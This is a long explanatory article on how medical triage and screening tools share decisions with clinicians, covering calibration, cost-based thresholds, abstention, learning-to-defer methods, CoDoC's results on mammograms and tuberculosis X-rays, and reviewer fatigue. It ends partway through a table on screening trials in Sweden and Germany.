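# Decision support that defers to people: confidence scores, abstention and feedback in triage and similar tools

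## How a model and a person share a decision

A decision support tool is software that gives a person a score, a ranking or a recommendation about a case, such as a patient in an emergency department, a mammogram, or a phone call about a child who may be at risk. Many of these tools help with triage, the sorting of cases by urgency or risk to decide whom to see first and who should see them. The output usually comes from a machine-learning model trained on past cases with known outcomes. For each new case, the model produces a score, ideally the probability that the case is positive. A case is positive if the condition in question is present, for example if the patient is critically ill or the tumour is malignant.

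Hospitals and agencies leave some or all of the resulting decisions to people, sometimes because the law requires it and often because the person has information the model lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for the same patient for years. The doctor can add knowledge of that patient to the general patterns a model has learned from millions of records. The hope is that the two together decide better than either would alone, but they often don't. Explaining why takes some ideas from statistics and psychology.

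### Four uses of a score

The least demanding use of a score is to order a queue. Scans with high scores go to the top of a radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every scan, so only the order matters, not whether the top score is 90% or 9%.

A tool can also advise on every case. A nurse or doctor sees the score, or a recommendation based on it, and then decides. The score's actual value matters here, because the person has to weigh it against everything else they know.

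Some tools use selective prediction, in which the model makes recommendations on some cases and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases that get a recommendation. At 80% coverage, the person gets no advice from the model on one case in five.

Finally, an organisation can let the model decide some cases alone and pass the others to people, a step known as deferral. Nalisnick and colleagues note that online platforms moderate content this way, with software removing what is obviously prohibited and human moderators judging the ambiguous posts. Deferral requires a rule for when to hand a case over, which some systems, such as CoDoC, learn from past cases.

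### Errors, base rates and ranking

A tool that sorts cases into "act" and "do not act" can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a case (a false negative). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. When scores of 10% or more counted as high risk, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly did not flag the other 296.

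These counts give two percentages that people easily confuse. Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours that the model flagged, 414 of 434, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged tumours that were malignant, 414 of 578, or 72%. A surgeon seeing a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, because nobody yet knows whether the tumour is malignant.

That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, which was 49% in the ADNEX data. Suppose the model flagged the same proportions of malignant and benign tumours in a population where only 5% were malignant. Among 1,000 women, it would flag about 48 of the 50 malignant tumours and about 339 of the 950 benign ones, so only one flag in eight would be right. Triage usually deals with rare emergencies, so false alarms will tend to outnumber true ones even with a good tool. Plain accuracy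 is misleading for the same reason. If one patient in 100 is urgent, a tool that labels everybody non-urgent is right 99% of the time.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although the scores would then be too low to support major surgery even for a woman who almost certainly had cancer.

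### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, c_FP the cost of acting on a negative case, and c_FN the cost of failing to act on a positive one, with each cost measured relative to the right decision for that case.

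Someone who acts pays c_FP if the case turns out negative, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FP. Someone who does not act pays c_FN if the case turns out positive, so the expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing an urgent case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, chance that the patient is urgent. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of being urgent, acting on all of them would on average produce 95 false alarms and find five urgent cases. That is 19 false alarms for each urgent case found, so the harm from the false alarms equals the harm avoided by finding the urgent cases. A nurse who calls a doctor to a patient with a 6% chance of being urgent is therefore deciding correctly, even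 though the patient is very likely fine.

People disagree about how to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of unnecessary treatment. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries what risk threshold they would use with ADNEX to decide on major surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. They object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because it treats the two errors as equally bad, which they almost never are in medicine.

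The same weights can be used to score a whole tool. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold (1 to 9 for a threshold of 10%). At that threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for major surgery on every woman in the data. Operating on everyone scores nearly as well because half the tumours are malignant and a miss counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary operation. Even with an AUC of 0.91, ADNEX adds between one and two correctly treated cancers per 100 women.

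The rule assumes that the service can act on every case above the threshold, which is often not true in practice. If a department has four free beds and ten patients over 5%, capacity sets the threshold instead, and the ranking mostly determines which patients get the beds.

### Calibration

The cost rule compares p with a fixed number, so it works only if p is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases with a score of 20% should turn out positive.

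A reliability table is the simplest check. Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 past referrals with known outcomes, sorts them by score, and divides them into five bands of 200. The figures below are invented.

| Score band | Cases | Average score | Positive cases | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 200 | 2% | 2 | 1% | 1 point |
| 5% to 8% | 200 | 6% | 6 | 3% | 3 points |
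| 8% to 17% | 200 | 12% | 12 | 6% | 6 points |
| 17% to 35% | 200 | 24% | 24 | 12% | 12 points |
| Over 35% | 200 | 56% | 56 | 28% | 28 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap in the table, weighted by each band's share of the cases. It is zero when calibration is perfect. Here every band holds a fifth of the cases, so the ECE is (1 + 3 + 6 + 12 + 28) / 5, or 10 percentage points.

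This imaginary tool ranks cases well, since the share of positives rises from each band to the next. But its scores are twice as high as they should be, and with a threshold of 5% this leads to wrong decisions in the second band. Staff would act on all 200 cases there, raising 194 false alarms to find six positives. That is about 32 false alarms for each positive, well above the 19 that a 5% threshold allows. The gap is much larger in the top band, but it does no harm at this threshold because 28% and 56% are both above 5%. An average such as the ECE doesn't show which gaps affect decisions. It also depends on how the bands are drawn, and it is the same whether the scores are too high or too low, which is why Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of the whole curve to any single figure.

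Conversely, a tool can be well calibrated but useless for triage. If it gave all 1,000 referrals a score of 10%, the overall base rate, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish one referral from another.

Clinical models in practice can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the records of two million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

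### Repairing the scores

Developers can often correct miscalibration without retraining the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem to wide attention by showing that the large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older networks but far too confident. The paper compared several correction methods, all of which leave the trained model unchanged and use a separate set of cases with known outcomes to learn how to adjust its output.

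The correction usually works on the logit, the raw number z that a network produces before a standard S-shaped function σ turns it into a probability. Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and picks the a and b that best fit the known outcomes. Temperature scaling uses σ(z / T), with a single parameter T. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, so T = 2 turns 90% into 75%. A T below 1 pushes scores towards 0% or 100%. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 50%, so it could not correct the top band of the table above, where 56% should have been 28%. Platt scaling could come close, because b can shift all the scores down.

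Neither method changes the order of the cases (provided a is positive), so the AUC stays the same. Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, tested this on models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data. One model, MCAT, ranked brain tumour patients very well, scoring 0.817 on a survival version of the AUC, but failed a calibration test in all five splits of the data. Ghawami had to reconstruct these probabilities from risk scores, which may account for some of the error. Ghawami then trained the models afresh for breast cancer, and MCAT again failed in all five splits. Platt scaling cut the failures to two without changing the ranking.

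### Why the repair may not travel

Guo and colleagues state the assumption that the cases used to fit the correction come from the same population as the cases the model is later used on. This is usually untrue at a new hospital, where disease may be rarer, patients may be older or sicker, and the laboratory may use different equipment. Populations also shift over time as referral habits and treatments change.

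A change in the base rate is the easiest of these to deal with. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) tests a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy on an outside group of 100 patients, in whom the condition was less common. The AUC was similar, at 0.718 compared with 0.708 before, but the model overestimated the risk. The true odds were on average roughly a third of the predicted odds.

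If two hospitals differ only in their base rate, the share of cases that are positive, a formula proved by Elkan can correct a model's scores without retraining. The formula multiplies a case's odds by the odds of the new base rate and divides by the odds of the old one. For example, a score of 10% at a hospital where 20% of cases are positive becomes about 2.3% at a hospital where 5% are, and the case drops below a 5% threshold. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before the laboratory culture is ready, offers this correction in its web application, so that an outside hospital can enter its local resistance rate. The correction is valid only if the model's inputs follow the same distribution at both hospitals for resistant infections, and likewise for non-resistant ones.

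Chest X-rays show what happens when that condition fails. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on Stanford's CheXpert images, fitted temperature scaling there, and tested the result on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. The temperature scaling brought no consistent improvement in ECE, and in all four combinations of network and disease it raised the average confidence of the wrong predictions, in one case from 72% to 76%. The networks had been slightly too cautious on the Stanford images, so the fitted T was below 1, and at the new site it made mistakes look more certain. (The fitting set held only 202 images, which cannot have helped.)

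The researchers also mapped which parts of the image drove the predictions. For collapsed lungs, one network relied mostly on the upper right of the chest, where such cases cluster in the Stanford data. The same pattern appeared in all eight of its confident false alarms, and adjusting for the base rate would not correct this reliance on location.

Recalibrating on local cases with known outcomes is safer, but it requires a fair number of cases. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Once staff act on the scores, the outcomes change, which complicates later recalibration.

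### Too much weight and too little

Even when a score is perfectly calibrated, a person has to judge how much weight to give it. Automation bias means giving a tool's output too much weight, including when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to people overlooking signs of error and partly to their believing that the system's judgement is better than their own. It also notes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

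A model's suggestion can strongly influence the person making the decision. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partially. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so these figures do not carry over to any real product.

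Automation neglect means giving a tool's output too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found it in professional radiologists, whose performance did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions.

A count of overrides (decisions against the tool's recommendation) does not show whether people are rejecting good advice or following bad advice. A team that overrides 10% of recommendations may be rejecting correct ones, catching the tool's mistakes, or missing most of them. To find out, one has to know how often the tool was right when people followed it and when they overrode it. The same clinician can easily make both errors in one shift.

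Better calibration does not reliably fix either of them. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one user study in which people did better with scores deliberately skewed towards over- or underconfidence, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. This is possibly because people have their own information. A score that is right on average across all patients may still be wrong for those about whom the doctor already has a strong suspicion.

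### Person alone, model alone, both together

Complementarity means that the person and the tool together do better than either alone. Testing for it takes three measurements on comparable cases: the person without the tool, the model without the person, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a set of experiments that shows why all three are needed. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model alone 73%, and people with the model 69%. A trial that compared only people with and without the tool would have reported a gain of 14 percentage points and missed that the combination did worse than the model alone. In a bird identification task with the same set-up, the combination was complementary, with people alone right 81% of the time, the model alone 73%, and the two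 together 90%.

The hotel-review pattern is more typical. Across 106 experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the model, but when the model was stronger, adding a person made the results worse on average. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the model.

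The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report that people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The first figure is based on 1,955 measured effects and the second on only 171, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many came from tasks very different from hospital work, so neither average predicts how well a particular triage tool will perform.

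A service may have good reasons to keep a person in charge even where the model alone scores higher. The law may require it, or the measured task may leave out things that matter. The practical comparison is then between the person using the model and the person alone. The service can still use the model's score alone to see how much measured performance it gives up by keeping a person in charge.

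Sharing decisions between a model and a person may improve accuracy very little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports tests on 1,886 questions of several kinds, including factual questions and detecting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Routing by the model's confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

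A model's own accuracy figures don't show how well a person and the model decide together. A more accurate model can even make the team perform worse, as happened in a user study by Bansal and colleagues that Nalisnick and colleagues cite. Yet most studies of triage tools report the model's own accuracy. In a systematic review of AI in emergency triage, Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of adult patients and found an AUC of 0.874, but warned that such a figure doesn't establish better decisions at the thresholds clinicians use or better outcomes for patients. Ashour also projects that these tools might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. Even the worst combination of those numbers, ten extra false alarms for each additional illness caught, would be worthwhile if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. But the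 projection is based on assumed base rates and thresholds, not on counts of actual patients.

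## CoDoC: learning which cases to hand to a clinician

When a service can pay a person to look at a case, as well as act or not act on its score, the costs that set Elkan's threshold also give a rule for deferral. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns such a rule for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening.

### The deferral rule

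The model should hand over a case when

model's expected loss > reviewer's expected loss + cost of review.

Suppose again that a missed case carries a loss of 19 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so the threshold for acting is 5%. Suppose also that handing a case to a reviewer carries an average loss of 0.5, made up of 0.3 for the reviewer's mistakes and 0.2 for the reviewer's time. If the model keeps a case that has probability p of being positive, it chooses the action with the lower expected loss. When p is below 5%, it does nothing, and the expected loss is 19p. When p is above 5%, it acts, and the expected loss is 1 − p.

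| Score | Model's better action | Loss if the model decides | Loss if a person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.19 | 0.50 | Model |
| 4% | Do nothing | 0.76 | 0.50 | Person |
| 5% | Either | 0.95 | 0.50 | Person |
| 30% | Act | 0.70 | 0.50 | Person |
| 60% | Act | 0.40 | 0.50 | Model |

Handing over has the lowest expected loss when 19p and 1 − p are both above 0.5, which happens for scores between about 2.6% and 50%. This range is skewed towards low scores because a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. Many of the cases in it are therefore very probably negative, and the reviewer is most valuable at 5%, where the other two actions have equal expected losses.

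Calibration matters even more here than it does for a tool that only gives advice, because no clinician sees the cases the model keeps. Nobody can notice that a patient seems sicker than the score suggests. If the model scores a case at 1% when the true risk is 4%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.19, keeps the case and does nothing. The true expected loss is 0.76, compared with 0.5 for a handover. Over 1,000 such cases, the service would miss 40 positives instead of the expected ten, and the total loss would be 760 instead of the 500 from handing them all over.

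### From rejecting cases to modelling the reviewer

The idea of letting a machine withhold an answer goes back at least to 1957, when C. K. Chow published a design for recognising printed characters. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each rejection a fixed penalty d. The machine should reject a character when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − d. If d is 0.1, it reads only characters for which that probability is at least 90%.

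In selective prediction, developers measure how the error rate changes as coverage falls, without having to assign a penalty to rejection. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases with the lowest confidence contain 60 of those errors. Abstaining on those 200 leaves 40 errors in 800 cases, so the error rate drops from 10% to 5% at 80% coverage. A coverage curve plots this trade-off for every cut-off, and the service picks a point on it.

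Accuracy does not always improve as coverage falls. Doku proves that raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy if and only if the system is, on average, no more accurate on the cases dropped at each step than on the cases kept. In Doku's tests, this condition nearly always held when the uncertainty came from missing data, including in hospital triage records, but it often failed when the world had changed since the data were collected. For example, when film ratings were split by date, abstaining where the system had few past ratings broke the condition as often as abstaining at random, because a long history can reflect tastes that a viewer no longer has.

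A coverage curve also counts only the model's mistakes. Whoever reviews the 200 cases in the example may do badly on them too. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, accounts for the person's errors. If all errors are equally serious and review is free, it hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the model is 70% sure of its answer, but clinicians get only 60% of such cases right. Chow's rule might reject the case, but learning to defer leaves it with the model. If the model is 90% sure and clinicians are right 97% of the time, the case should go to a clinician. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert may have information the model lacks, and so may beat even the best possible model of the available data.

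Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model and a deferral rule together from samples of an expert's decisions. The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer", and the system follows whichever is highest. On every training case, the loss function rewards the network for raising the output of the true answer. If the expert got that case right, it also rewards the network for raising "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the same classifier and deferral rule as minimising the errors the model and expert make as a team. Two practical drawbacks in a hospital are that the method needs the expert's decisions on the training cases and requires retraining the diagnostic model.

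### Conformal prediction as a way to abstain

Split conformal prediction is another way to decide when a model should abstain. It needs no costs, only an error rate that the service is willing to tolerate. With two possible outcomes, it works like this:

1. Set aside some cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A malignant tumour scored at 80% gets 0.2, and a benign tumour scored at 80% gets 0.8.
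3. Choose the tolerated error rate, say 10%, and sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the 90th. (With n cases, it is the number at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.)
4. For a new case, keep every outcome for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most q.
5. If exactly one outcome is left, the model gives it as the answer. Otherwise the model abstains.

Suppose q is 0.7. An outcome then stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. If a case is scored at 20%, only "negative" stays in the set, and the model answers. Any case scored between 30% and 70%, such as one at 40%, keeps both outcomes and goes to a person.

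The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, provided the new case comes from the same population as the 99. The new case's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 90% is an average over all cases, including those on which the model abstains. When it abstains, it gives a set containing both outcomes, which always counts as correct. If it does this for 600 of 1,000 cases, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the other 400, making the model wrong on a quarter of the cases it answers. When positive cases are rare, the average, like plain accuracy, can also hide a failure on the patients who matter most. Calibrating separately on positive and negative cases fixes this problem.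 The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a hospital with different patients.

It also doesn't account for the reviewer, who may do no better than the model on the cases handed over. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tries to combine the two ideas by using conformal prediction to route cases among several experts without training a deferral model.

### How CoDoC sets its band

Hospitals usually can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and the manufacturer owns the code and the training data. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an add-on designed to work without changing the diagnostic model. For a new patient, CoDoC takes only the model's score as input and either accepts the model's verdict or sends the images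 through the normal clinical process, without AI.

CoDoC learns which cases to hand to a clinician from a tuning set of past cases. For each case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion, and the truth as established by a biopsy or other follow-up. It does not use the images themselves. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say that CoDoC typically needs a few hundred cases. The British tuning set was much larger, with 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers. The researchers fitted the rule on a fifth of the cases and used the rest to choose between versions of it.

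CoDoC sorts the tuning cases into four groups by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. For each group, it estimates how often the model gives each score. These four distributions are enough to work out whether the clinician or the model does better at any given score.

For example, take scores just above the model's own threshold, where the model would recall a woman for more tests. Suppose 3% of all women with cancer and 1% of all healthy women have scores in this range, and that clinicians would clear 20% of those with cancer and 80% of those without. Handing these cases to clinicians loses 0.6 percentage points of sensitivity and gains 0.8 points of specificity (the share of healthy women whom the process clears). If the service gives both measures equal weight, the cases should go to a clinician. If it gives sensitivity double weight, the loss is 1.2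 against a gain of 0.8, so the model should decide. Below the threshold, handing cases over can raise sensitivity, since a clinician may find cancers that the model would miss, but it can also lower specificity, since the clinician may recall healthy women.

CoDoC repeats this for every score and hands over the cases where the clinician has the advantage. These cases usually have scores in a middle band. The model classifies patients with scores below the band as healthy and those with scores above it as having the disease.

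A simpler method is to try many pairs of cut-offs and keep the pair that does best on the tuning cases. But a small tuning set may contain only a few dozen cancers, so many different pairs score equally well. CoDoC smooths the four curves first, so that the advantage changes gradually with the score and crosses zero at definite points, which become the edges of the band. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but smoothing did better on new patients when there were fewer than about 1,000 tuning cases.

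The scores don't have to be calibrated. If cases scored at 1% have a 4% risk, the tuning data will contain the extra positives, and the band will shift to include them. But this only works if the tuning cases resemble the patients the hospital will see.

### Mammograms

The main test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a further reader may settle the case. The researchers had the readers' original decisions, so they could compare readers alone, the model alone and the two together.

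| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Sensitivity is low throughout because doctors found some of the 414 cancers up to three years later, and these may not have been visible on the original images.

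Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure is based on a fall in readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Based on the table, the drop in false positives seems smaller, at about 21%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. That would still spare around 200 of these women an unnecessary recall, but no person would look at the mammograms of about two in three women.

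The value of the setting that finds more cancers depends heavily on how misses are weighted against false alarms. It would have caught about 14 more cancers than double reading did, but it would also have raised about 250 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra cancer. That is only just worthwhile if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The increase in false alarms still qualifies as "non-inferior" because the study's margin was five percentage points.

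A service could save still more labour by handing cases to a single reader. In the version with fewer false alarms, that reader would see about 15% of the mammograms, but this version found fewer cancers than double reading.

CoDoC also improved results in several harder tests. At a New York hospital, a different manufacturer's model was much less specific than the radiologists (70.0% against 84.5%). CoDoC raised specificity to 90.9% at the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, while halving the number of readings. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by three points. The researchers also tested the model trained on British and other American data at a new American screening centre. The model's accuracy fell there, but CoDoC, once tuned on local cases, did better than both the model and the local readers. The researchers report an improvement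 even with 40 tuning cases.

Combining the model with a clinician did not always beat the better of the two. For British women over 70, the model had a much lower specificity than the first reader. CoDoC had no information about age, but it handed more of these women's cases to clinicians. This made up much of the difference, though CoDoC's specificity still did not exceed the first reader's.

### Tuberculosis

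The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays of 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In this setting, X-rays are used to triage people for Xpert, a more expensive genetic test for the bacteria. The evaluation treated the Xpert result as the correct diagnosis. Five companies' products and a group of three radiologists had read all the images independently. Half of the cases were used for tuning and half for testing.

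For three of the five products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the product alone, without losing sensitivity. A radiologist would have had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. CoDoC achieved these gains even though all five products were more accurate than the radiologists. People who are less accurate overall can still improve the result if they are better on a recognisable group of cases.

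CoDoC did not improve on the two most accurate products. To find out whether a better rule could have, Dvijotham and colleagues calculated the most that any rule based on the score could gain. They allowed up to ten separate score bands and fitted them directly to the test cases, which would be invalid in a normal evaluation. Even this barely improved on the products alone. The radiologists may well have caught some of these products' mistakes, but nobody could tell from the score which cases those were. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying anyone to review deferred cases.

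All these results come from retrospective simulations. The researchers took decisions that clinicians had made years earlier and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between those decisions and the model's. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical". Trials have since tested related designs in working screening programmes.

### Reviewers who are busy, different or tired

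CoDoC treats the clinician as a single process with fixed accuracy and no time limit. Much of the research since 2025 aims to relax those assumptions.

Time is the most obvious limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer questions or pass them to a queue of experts. Every handover makes later cases wait longer, so the cost of review should include that delay and rise with the length of the queue. In the worked example above, if a backlog raises the cost of review from 0.2 to 0.5, the band shrinks from 2.6–50% to about 4.2–20%. At a cost of 0.65 or more, the model should keep every case.

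Their system also has to learn how reliable the model is while in use, but it gets the right answer only for the questions it hands over. If it initially overestimates the model's accuracy on some type of question, it will stop handing those questions over and never get the answers needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, which sends more cases to the experts early on. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right, an assumption no hospital can make.

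When there are several reviewers, a deferral algorithm tends to overload the best one. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, tested this on images of colon tissue that three pathologists had classified with accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%. The model, which was 82% accurate, was set to handle about a quarter of the images. With no constraint on how the rest were divided, the algorithm sent 46% of all the images to the best pathologist and 12% to the weakest. When the researchers required an even split, each pathologist got between 23% and 26%, and the team's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.4%. That seems a small loss, particularly as the simulation assumes that the best pathologist would stay 99% accurate under nearly twice the load. On another dataset, with eight annotators, dividing the work evenly improved accuracy, because the annotator who did best in training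 did not do best in testing.

More reviewers can also make training harder. The best rule is still a simple comparison between the model's chance of being right and that of the best available expert. But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that extending Mozannar and Sontag's loss to many experts distorts what the network learns. The loss rewards every expert who was right, so a case that six of eight experts got right weighs seven times as much as in ordinary training, and the network concentrates on easy cases. An earlier fix rewards only one correct expert per case, but this lowers the others' scores and can hide a specialist who is good at something rare. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each expert a separate output that estimates only that expert's chance of being right.

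The standard methods also need every expert's opinion on every training case, which hospitals seldom have. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm estimates the missing opinions from the available ones, refits the model, and repeats both steps until the results settle. On the colon images with two pathologists, accuracy averaged over the whole coverage curve was 89.5% with complete opinions and 88.4% with 70% of them missing. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which opinions to request, favouring cases on which the candidate rules still disagree. This method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual requests.

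Finally, reviewers get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They train a deferral rule that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week, the whole system had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 with an ordinary deferral rule. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real radiology department should expect a smaller gain. They also tested the rule on real answers from three people labelling everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

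In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) go further and treat fatigue as something the algorithm causes, because each handover adds to the reviewer's workload and so affects the accuracy of later decisions. Their method plans a whole session at once and keeps the share of cases handed over between set limits. It, too, has only been tried with simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues warn that a system that records how often each expert is right could easily become a way of monitoring staff.

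### The person after the handover

Even the methods that model fatigue assume that a handover does not itself change how the person decides. CoDoC's estimates come from clinicians who read the images without AI and as part of a full caseload. After a handover, the clinician would see only the cases in the band and would know that the model had not decided them. Dvijotham and colleagues list this assumption among the study's limitations.

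Deferral can greatly change the mix of cases a clinician sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over 10% of all the images, these included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A radiologist used to seeing a few collapsed lungs in every hundred images would see many more, and the same team's experiment with lay volunteers suggests that a lopsided mix can itself make people less accurate.

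If that happened in the worked example, and the reviewer's loss on the cases handed over rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the right band would narrow from 2.6–50% to 3.7–30%. A system tuned on the old decisions would keep using the wider band and send people many cases that the model could decide with lower loss.

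## Mammography screening: letting the score decide how many people look

CoDoC's results came from replaying decisions radiologists had made years earlier. Since 2021, researchers in Sweden, Germany and Spain have tested related designs in working screening programmes. In all three countries, a model scores each exam (one woman's set of mammograms), and the score affects how much human attention the exam gets.

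| Study | Exams with lower scores | Exams with the highest scores | What radiologists see while reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist reads scores 1 to 9 | Two radiologists read score 10 | Marks on suspicious areas |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists read them, many with a "normal" tag | Two radiologists read them, with a warning for anyone who dismisses one | Only the tag, until a warning appears |
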